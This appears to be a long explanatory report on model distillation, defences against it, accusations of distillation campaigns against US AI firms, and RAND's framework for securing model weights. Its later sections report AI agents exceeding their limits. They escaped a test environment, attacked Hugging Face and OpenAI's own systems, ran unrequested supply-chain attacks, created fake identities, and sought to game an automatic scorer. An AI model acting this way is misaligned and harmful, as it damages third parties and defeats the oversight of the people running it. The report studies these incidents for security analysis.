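A more sophisticated method, antidistillation sampling, changes how the teacher chooses its tokens so that students learn less from them. Javaheri and colleagues tested it on very small models at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the first two strengths, the student was worse after distillation, but reinforcement learning then removed almost all of the difference. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the teacher had little performance left to copy. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

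*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having another model rewrite the teacher's traces, and reports cutting students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had measured students after further reinforcement learning, so the lasting effect may be much smaller.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes altering answers only when a query looks like distillation. The system then changes the style of the model's reasoning as the model writes it, in a way meant to keep the final answer correct. Ordinary customers would notice no change unless the detector flagged their queries by mistake. The defence depends on how well the detector identifies distillation. Jiang's paraphrasing results also raise some doubt about whether changing the style works, although changing the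 reasoning as the model writes it might work better than rewording it afterwards.

### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, such as a slight preference for certain words. If a student trained on that text picks up the pattern, the teacher's developer can look for it in the student's answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that this helps identify a distilled model afterwards. It doesn't prevent the distillation, and the student keeps what it has learned.

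In principle, watermarks barely affect users, because any one answer looks normal and stays just as useful. Jiang describes them as leaving quality intact, though he didn't test any. But it is hard to make them last. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* puts its watermark in the reasoning traces. If the provider shows only summaries, a distiller never sees those traces, and a model that expands the summaries uses its own wording. Reinforcement learning could weaken the pattern further, since it rewards correct answers rather than the teacher's wording. A watermark that survives simple fine-tuning might therefore fail against the more thorough attacker that Javaheri and colleagues describe.

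All defences that change or withhold answers have trouble separating customers from distillers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher may request for their work and a distiller may request to train a model. Leaving out steps makes the proof less useful to both. They suggest that defences could work better by analysing queries in batches, because a distiller needs thousands of answers and each request may look ordinary on its own.

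## What is known about distillation campaigns against frontier models?

Nearly all public evidence about real distillation campaigns comes from the US government and the American companies whose models were the targets. The companies keep their logs private, so outsiders have to judge most accusations by how much detail the accusers give and whether separate accounts agree.

### The accusations of February 2026

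Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made accusations of distillation in February 2026. On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its ability to reason in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It named nobody, but said such attempts came from researchers and private companies around the world. It saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

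In a letter to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, OpenAI reported evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", some of them using new methods of disguise (Defense One, 2026). The committee's 2025 report had already called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1, according to written testimony by Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute.

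Anthropic published the most detailed report on 23 February. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts were after | Main grounds for blaming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
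| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

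DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. In some of its exchanges, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which produces scores for reinforcement learning. Those scores could help train a model without giving it any of Claude's answers to imitate.

### The US government's account

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, sent government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models on an industrial scale. The memorandum named no company. It committed the government to sharing intelligence with American developers and looking for ways to hold the distillers accountable, The Next Web reported. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's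 *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

The US government's fullest account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory dated 8 September (AA26-251A). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*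 (2026) reports that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

### Larger numbers from Anthropic

In late June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, as Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, noted. It gave fuller figures on 10 September in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers many kinds of misuse. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the counts by company:

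- **Alibaba:** more than 151 million exchanges from May to July, through over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, with a peak of almost 3 million a day
- **Moonshot:** more than 23 million exchanges in the same three months
- **DeepSeek:** more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July
- **Z.AI, also known as Zhipu:** more than 3.4 million exchanges in June and July

Anthropic also accused MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The government's advisory lists six companies, including StepFun but not Xiaomi or SenseTime. StepFun is not among the seven companies Anthropic accused.

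Anthropic said Moonshot and DeepSeek had also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers and thought they came from Kimi. According to a Reuters report carried by the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic alleged that both companies used the responses as training data and that some of the conversations contained sensitive information. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it didn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding.

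OpenAI has since made a similar accusation. It said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

### How strong is the evidence?

The most persuasive evidence connects accounts to particular people. If request metadata led to named researchers at DeepSeek, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But Anthropic described this evidence without publishing it, so nobody outside the company and its partners can check the match.

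In the Alibaba case, Anthropic treated the 151 million exchanges as one campaign because all the accounts used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning. The shared prompt is good evidence that the accounts were coordinated, but showing that they were operated for Alibaba requires some further link.

Resellers make attribution harder still. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies reached it through proxy services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A count of accounts in such a network may therefore include some that the accused company never used. A count of exchanges may also include other customers' requests, unless the provider can separate them from the distillation traffic.

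The number of accusers adds only some weight to the accusations, because the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own findings. American companies and agencies already share information about distillation, and the April memorandum promised more sharing. For most of the accused companies, the advisory lists the models they distilled and the skills they wanted but does not explain how the agencies know this.

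It also contains at least one apparent mistake. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong. It is also unclear why Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download. Neither problem disproves the main accusation, but both suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly.

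Some of the best independent evidence comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an article published in The Straits Times. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers leave little doubt that training on US models' output is common. However, they describe it openly and don't show that anyone used fraudulent accounts or that a company's flagship model depended on the results.

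### What do query counts say about the models?

The number of exchanges is only loosely related to how much a company's model learned, because the company may discard most of the answers. A small number of well-chosen examples can also be very useful, as Muennighoff and colleagues showed with 1,000. DeepSeek trained the smaller models it distilled from R1 on 800,000 examples, so the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it in February could have been enough to matter. The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba are nearly 190 times as many as the examples DeepSeek used, but Qwen may not have learned proportionally more from them.

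Comparisons over time are just as difficult. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times the figure in Anthropic's February report. Distillation may have grown enormously, or Anthropic may have become much better at finding it. Anthropic didn't say what period the February figure covered, so the two can't be compared as daily rates.

The April memorandum, as quoted by Asia Times, says that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". This agrees with the experiments on student models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios was concerned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

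The September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but don't establish how much of their progress came from it. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lawfare reported that DeepSeek said its V4 model trailed the best models by about three to six months, a gap compatible with either view.

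The agencies' claim about cost is better supported. They call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data, so nobody should have read it as the full cost of the model.

If distillation were the core of Chinese AI development, new releases should slow down when distillation becomes harder. In October 2026, Anthropic said new defences had cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning by 90% to 99%, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and that one person familiar with the matter said anti-distillation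 safeguards were part of the reason.

This comes from only one anonymous source and concerns one model. The same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, and said a new design let it match models three or four times larger. A US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres also took effect on 19 November, so the causes of any later delays will be hard to tell apart. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation would mostly slow the updates between major releases, which depend on further training of an existing model, while limits on computing would have more effect on the large training runs behind a new flagship. If he is right, distillation speeds up Chinese developers' work considerably but doesn't replace the ability to train a strong base model.

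### How the accused replied

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. At a July meeting with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

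The accused companies have said much less. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. That could be true even if Moonshot queried Claude through fraudulent accounts, as it is accused of doing. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's letter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. This is weak evidence either way, because a company facing possible sanctions has good reasons not to discuss details.

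All three American companies accept that distillation is ordinary practice, but they object to it when it is done without permission, especially through disguised accounts. Anthropic says frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Google sells distillation services to its cloud customers. OpenAI told the House committee that distillation has legitimate uses, but that it forbids using its outputs to make "imitation frontier AI models", as quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. China's government also encourages distillation for industry, but the Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

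The American companies making these accusations have a commercial interest in being believed. Chinese models compete with theirs at much lower prices, so they would benefit from sanctions and from doubts about the origin of those models. In its February post, Anthropic also argued for export controls on chips, which it has long supported, and said Chinese companies' rapid progress was wrongly taken as proof that the controls had failed. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, but not to assume that the accusations are false. However, Anthropic says it also gave up significant revenue by blocking distillers.

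Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. A similar distinction could apply to distillation, where buying answers openly seems less objectionable than getting them through false identities. The charge of hypocrisy weakens the companies' moral complaint but is irrelevant to whether the campaigns happened.

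### Finding the accounts

To find distillers, providers look for patterns across many accounts. The signs Anthropic lists include a very large number of requests concentrated on a few skills, repetitive prompts and coordinated activity. The agencies add round-the-clock use without the pauses a person would take, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company.

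Distillers spread their requests over several providers and cloud platforms, so one company may see only part of a campaign. The agencies therefore recommend that companies compare findings. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities. It also checks identities more strictly for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which distillers had often exploited.

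Anthropic's figures suggest that these methods work, though nobody has verified the figures independently. Anthropic says it banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. But it expects distillers to keep adapting to its defences indefinitely, and it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new ones. The reported fall in distillation may also partly reflect distillers who moved to another provider or found a method that Anthropic can't yet detect.

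Wrongly blocking even a small share of legitimate requests matters because legitimate customers vastly outnumber distillers on most services. Anthropic says its filters block less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. On a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day, a 0.1% error rate would still block 100,000 of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests in areas where the error rate is below 0.1%.

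The agencies also suggest that providers quietly send suspected distillers to weaker models or vary the style and reasoning of their answers. An innocent customer could then pay for worse answers without finding out, whereas a blocked customer would know that something went wrong. Quiet changes are easier to justify for confirmed distillers than for accounts that are only suspicious.

### Is distillation theft?

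Distillation isn't theft of weights in the sense of a literal copy. The accusers use several other descriptions, which have different legal consequences.

Breach of contract is the easiest to support. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms have a similar restriction. The advisory's executive summary accuses the six companies of violating terms of use and doesn't use the word "theft". A breach normally gives the provider a claim against its customer, but here that customer may be a false identity or a reseller in another country, so closing the account is often the only practical remedy.

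Google calls distillation intellectual-property theft as well as a breach of its terms. Reuters, however, describes distillation itself as "not illegal", and it isn't obvious what property a distiller takes when it pays for an answer and keeps it. The theft claim is easier to make for hidden reasoning, which the provider deliberately withholds and could argue is a trade secret. That argument would be much weaker for ordinary answers, which the provider sells to anyone who accepts its terms.

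Anthropic says the proxy networks use false identities and stolen payment methods. Paying with a stolen card is criminal fraud whether or not the model's answers are used for training, but the reseller may have committed it rather than the AI company that bought access from it.

The public evidence so far best supports a claim of breach of terms, often through deception. "Theft" is a stronger charge, and a government that applied it to every kind of distillation would also condemn academic work such as the Shanghai project. Some Chinese developers seem unsure where the boundary lies. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers had asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of outputs for training.

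Whether distillation is called theft could affect how the US and Chinese governments respond to it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation becomes intellectual-property theft. Chinese officials used the same threshold when they said they might act.

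According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the US had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. The November chip rule applies to companies with headquarters in China whether or not they distilled anything. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some overseas data centres that already rent large amounts of advanced computing power to such companies must get US permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

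## Which attackers can carry out which attacks?

The companies accused of distillation needed thousands of accounts and people who knew how to train a model. Copying the weight files takes different skills. A hobbyist is a much smaller threat than a foreign intelligence service, so RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* divides attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and estimates how likely each class is to succeed with each of the 38 vectors.

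### Five classes of attack

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5 for short.

| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
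| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for an insider, access to sensitive systems |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications |
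| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades |

These definitions apply to operations rather than the organisations that run them. A skilled hacking group counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever is vulnerable, but may count as OC3 when it spends months on one company. The strongest states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of operations reach OC5. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

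The budgets can mislead because a state that already has hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost. RAND therefore warns that the full cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to whether a state can afford it. The scale also fits distillation poorly because it measures experience in security and espionage. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned their student model in 7 GPU-hours, well within an amateur's $1,000 budget, but a hacker may not know how to train a model.

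### What a feasibility score measures

RAND scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each class. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The table has the 2024 scores for the five AI-specific vectors and, for comparison, two that every company faces.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-triggered code execution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
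| Intentional ML supply-chain compromise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws in the ML stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Each score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation against one target makes progress towards the weights. Completing one step of a longer attack on the weights counts as a success, but taking over a random laptop with no useful permissions doesn't. RAND assumes the target is an average technology company with only basic, widely available security, plus any particular defence the vector is meant to defeat, such as tamper-resistant hardware. To succeed, the attacker has to find a weakness, be able to exploit it and consider the attack worth the cost and risk.

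A high score therefore doesn't mean that an attacker is likely to steal a model. If an attack needs three independent steps and each has a 70% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds only about 34% of the time (0.7³). A frontier developer should also have better security than the average company.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that at least one will succeed. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success, the most that a score of 1 allows. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. RAND describes attacks with a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", which is reasonable for a single attempt but much too reassuring if many groups are trying.

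The 89% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Part of each score is the chance that the target has a usable weakness. If one company in five has a certain flaw, and anyone can exploit it, ten attempts on the same company have only a 20% chance of success, while ten attempts on different companies will probably succeed at least once. The 89% is therefore a better guide to the risk for the whole industry, or from attackers who keep changing their methods, than to the risk from one group repeating the same attack.

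The score of 3 for extraction by OC5 looks high, because researchers have recovered only the last layer of a production language model. It may reflect the generous definition of success, or a belief that states have unpublished methods. The scores for distillation look too low for the companies that Anthropic and the US government accuse of it, which seem to have collected millions of training examples. But those companies wanted useful capabilities, and RAND's experts may have been thinking of a much closer copy of the model.

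### Where the experts agreed and differed

The scores come from the 32 experts who helped RAND choose its vectors. They first gave their own estimates, then commented on RAND's draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. RAND calls each score a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. A score may therefore depend on a few people's views, and the drafts may have influenced the experts who saw them.

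The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as stealing passwords. They differed much more about physical break-ins, human intelligence and supply-chain attacks. Their answers varied especially widely on side-channel attacks and access to large numbers of zero-days.

Most experts agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific vectors was very uncertain, both in 2024 and for the future, though their estimates may still have differed widely. RAND marked all five of these vectors, along with social engineering and password cracking, as likely to change very rapidly.

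The experts also agreed much more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about states, likely because most advanced state attacks seem to stay secret, while criminal attacks often become public when the victim reports them or the thieves sell the data. RAND also found that even some senior security experts didn't know about certain offensive tools or assumed they were infeasible, so an expert without access to secret information could easily underestimate a state.

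RAND thinks its scores may be too low for two other reasons. Most intrusions by advanced groups go unnoticed for years. The analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, and a company would have more trouble protecting its weights from its own government if that government's intelligence services used state power against domestic targets.

### Insiders

The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that companies should put a lot of effort into reducing it. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

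This grouping makes the OC3 scores hard to interpret. RAND bases each score on whichever member of the class is best at that attack, so the 4 for finding a zero-day probably describes a hacking group, not a disgruntled researcher. The researcher may not need a zero-day, because someone who already has permission to read the weights only has to get the files out. An outsider can also recruit such a person. Bribery and extortion both score 1 for OC2 but 4 for OC3, one of the biggest jumps in RAND's table.

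The AI-specific routes are therefore not necessarily the most likely. For every class of attacker, social engineering scores at least as high as any AI-specific vector, and for amateurs and lone professionals it scores higher. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks also required no AI-specific attack, because approved recipients already had the files. A company that spent most of its security budget on defending against extraction and prompt injection could still lose its weights to a disgruntled employee.

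The order might be different at a company with unusually good conventional security. If its staff recognise deceptive messages and its software is always up to date, a flaw in a new model server could be the easiest way in. RAND's scores describe an average company, so they don't show whether this is true.

### AI models on cyber ranges and real software

RAND also assumes in its classes that an attacker's skill comes from people, but AI models can now supply some of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In results from May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to a second-hand account, Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds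 Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

A cyber range must contain a route to its goal, but a real company may have no weakness that the attacker can find. The security company Irregular avoids this problem by testing models on real software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, some of them in widely used software. But Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any in the hardest group. OpenAI says Astra also found and used two zero-days in a test that only required it to exploit known flaws.

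Models sometimes attack targets they weren't asked to attack. In July 2026, AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated network to break into and a live internet connection for downloading tools. OpenAI reports that the model took two unauthorised actions outside the simulated network. AISI thinks unclear instructions may have contributed, since nobody had told the model which uses of the internet were allowed.

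In September, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used simulated targets and had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In independent tests described in OpenAI's system card (its safety report on the model), Astra also created fake identities and attacked simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

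OpenAI's result seems to contradict AISI's. In OpenAI's testing, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The two results may be compatible, because AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on a model's ability as well as its tendency to overstep. Sol might overstep more often but also fail more often, or Astra might stay within the authorised target in OpenAI's test but not in AISI's. This tendency matters less when estimating what a human attacker could do with the model, because the attacker would ask for the attack.

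Repetition matters more with AI because a human team needs weeks or months for another serious attempt, while someone with enough computing power can just run the model again. At the success rates AISI measured, ten independent runs would include at least one completed attack about 97% of the time with Astra and 48% with Sol. Real maintainers might be harder to fool than simulated ones, and repeated attempts could alert them.

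### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence of what AI models can do to a real company comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. Both ran as many separate agents in an isolated environment, without the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers.

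The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrative access across several groups of machines. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and took private files belonging to a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

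METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an improvised board, 700 of which joined the attack. In July, OpenAI (2026) had said the models were looking for the test's solutions. But METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had got by cheating.

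The reported losses include no model weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also says the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. This is weak evidence that a developer's secret weights would be safe from a similar attack, because the agents were seeking information about a test and had no obvious use for a model. The intrusion lasted about two days, which was probably long enough to steal one, though limits on outgoing data might have slowed the theft.

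The agents' activity inside OpenAI is more relevant to frontier weights. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and obtained access tokens for the service that manages secrets there. OpenAI doesn't mention any access to weights in its account. It later moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys, possibly only to stop anyone from running the model.

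These agents don't clearly fit any of RAND's classes. They started inside OpenAI's systems, as an insider would, but they also found zero-days, which the insiders RAND describes rarely have the skill to do. An AI developer that runs capable agents near its weights may therefore face an intruder with both an insider's access and a hacking group's skill.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, when the agents were still attacking systems inside OpenAI. Staff traced the activity to the test but decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI didn't find evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

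### How have the 2024 scores aged?

The scores for amateurs (OC1) and lone professionals (OC2) finding flaws in software now look the most outdated. In 2024, RAND gave OC1 a 1 and OC2 a 2 for finding and exploiting an individual zero-day. OpenAI's agents found several zero-days within a few weeks, without a person directing them. Someone with little expertise but full access to a similar model could probably do much better than RAND's amateur. The same applies to flaws in the ML stack and perhaps to supply-chain attacks.

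Getting full access is the difficult part. Ordinary customers have to get past OpenAI's production safeguards, which the company says would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. OpenAI also gave some of the agents far more computing time than its products allow, so a $1,000 budget might not have been enough. Attackers could avoid the safeguards by using an open-weight model that is nearly as good, or by stealing a better model's weights, which they could then use to carry out further thefts.

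AI has less room to raise states' scores on RAND's scale, because OC4 and OC5 already score 4 or 5 on most ways of running unauthorised code. It might instead let states run many more operations at once. In 2024, RAND estimated that the strongest states could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and that number could rise considerably if AI agents do part of the work.

Other scores have probably changed much less. A model that can find software flaws doesn't make it much easier to break into a building or place a spy among a company's job applicants. It also doesn't remove the mathematical limits on extraction.

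The break-in also supports the view that AI-specific routes may not be the most likely ones. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. RAND lists both of these familiar methods outside its AI-specific category. An attacker using AI can search for old mistakes, such as a forgotten password, faster and in more places than a human team can, so these mistakes are becoming more dangerous.

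### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face says it detected and investigated the intrusion largely with its own AI, and it made the attack public four days before OpenAI realised that OpenAI's agents were involved. A developer can also use models to search its own systems for flaws before an attacker does, and it already knows the network and source code that an outsider has to discover. OpenAI is now expanding this kind of testing in its research environment.

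Safeguards that restrict attackers can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because it included malicious code and commands, The Record reports. Its team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which was GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access. Such programmes help enrolled defenders, but a small company might need to apply in the middle of an attack.

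Some of the new defences work only against a company's own agents. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI can read the reasoning of models it runs, but a bank or a rival AI developer can't read the reasoning of a model that is attacking it, and has to detect the attack from what the agents do on its network.

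It also takes longer to fix a flaw than to find one. NVIDIA needed 81 days to publish a fix for the Triton flaws that Wiz reported, and customers then had to install it. If models find flaws faster than suppliers and customers can fix them, attackers may benefit more at first, even if software eventually becomes safer. But a strict limit on outgoing data slows the theft of weights by an AI intruder as much as by a human one, provided the intruder can't change the limit. OpenAI says it is adding controls to stop programs in its research environment from altering their own network restrictions.

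## How do the categories shape threat analysis and security requirements?

A company can use RAND's list of attack vectors to check whether it has overlooked a way an attacker could get in, but the list doesn't show how much protection is enough. To set that standard, RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to withstand the matching class of attack, from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the strongest states (OC5).

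### From an attack vector to a security level

RAND collected possible security measures from government guidance, security reports, academic papers and its experts, then decided at which level each one becomes necessary. As a starting rule, it requires a measure against a particular vector from the lowest level whose matching attackers have a feasibility score above 1, meaning more than a 20% chance of success. Every level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

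Distillation, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 2 for OC3, so defences against it should begin at SL3, which is where RAND puts them. An SL3 company looks for queries that suggest distillation, both across one user's sessions and across all users at a given time. It blocks those queries and suspends the account in severe cases. It also limits the number of queries per second from the same credentials.

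Applying the rule to all 38 of the vectors that RAND scored gives the following result.

| Level where defences should begin | Number of vectors | AI-specific vectors among them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | Prompt-triggered code execution |
| SL2 | 5 | Flaws in the ML stack; intentional ML supply-chain compromise |
| SL3 | 14 | Model distillation |
| SL4 | 8 | Model extraction |
| SL5 | 1 | None |

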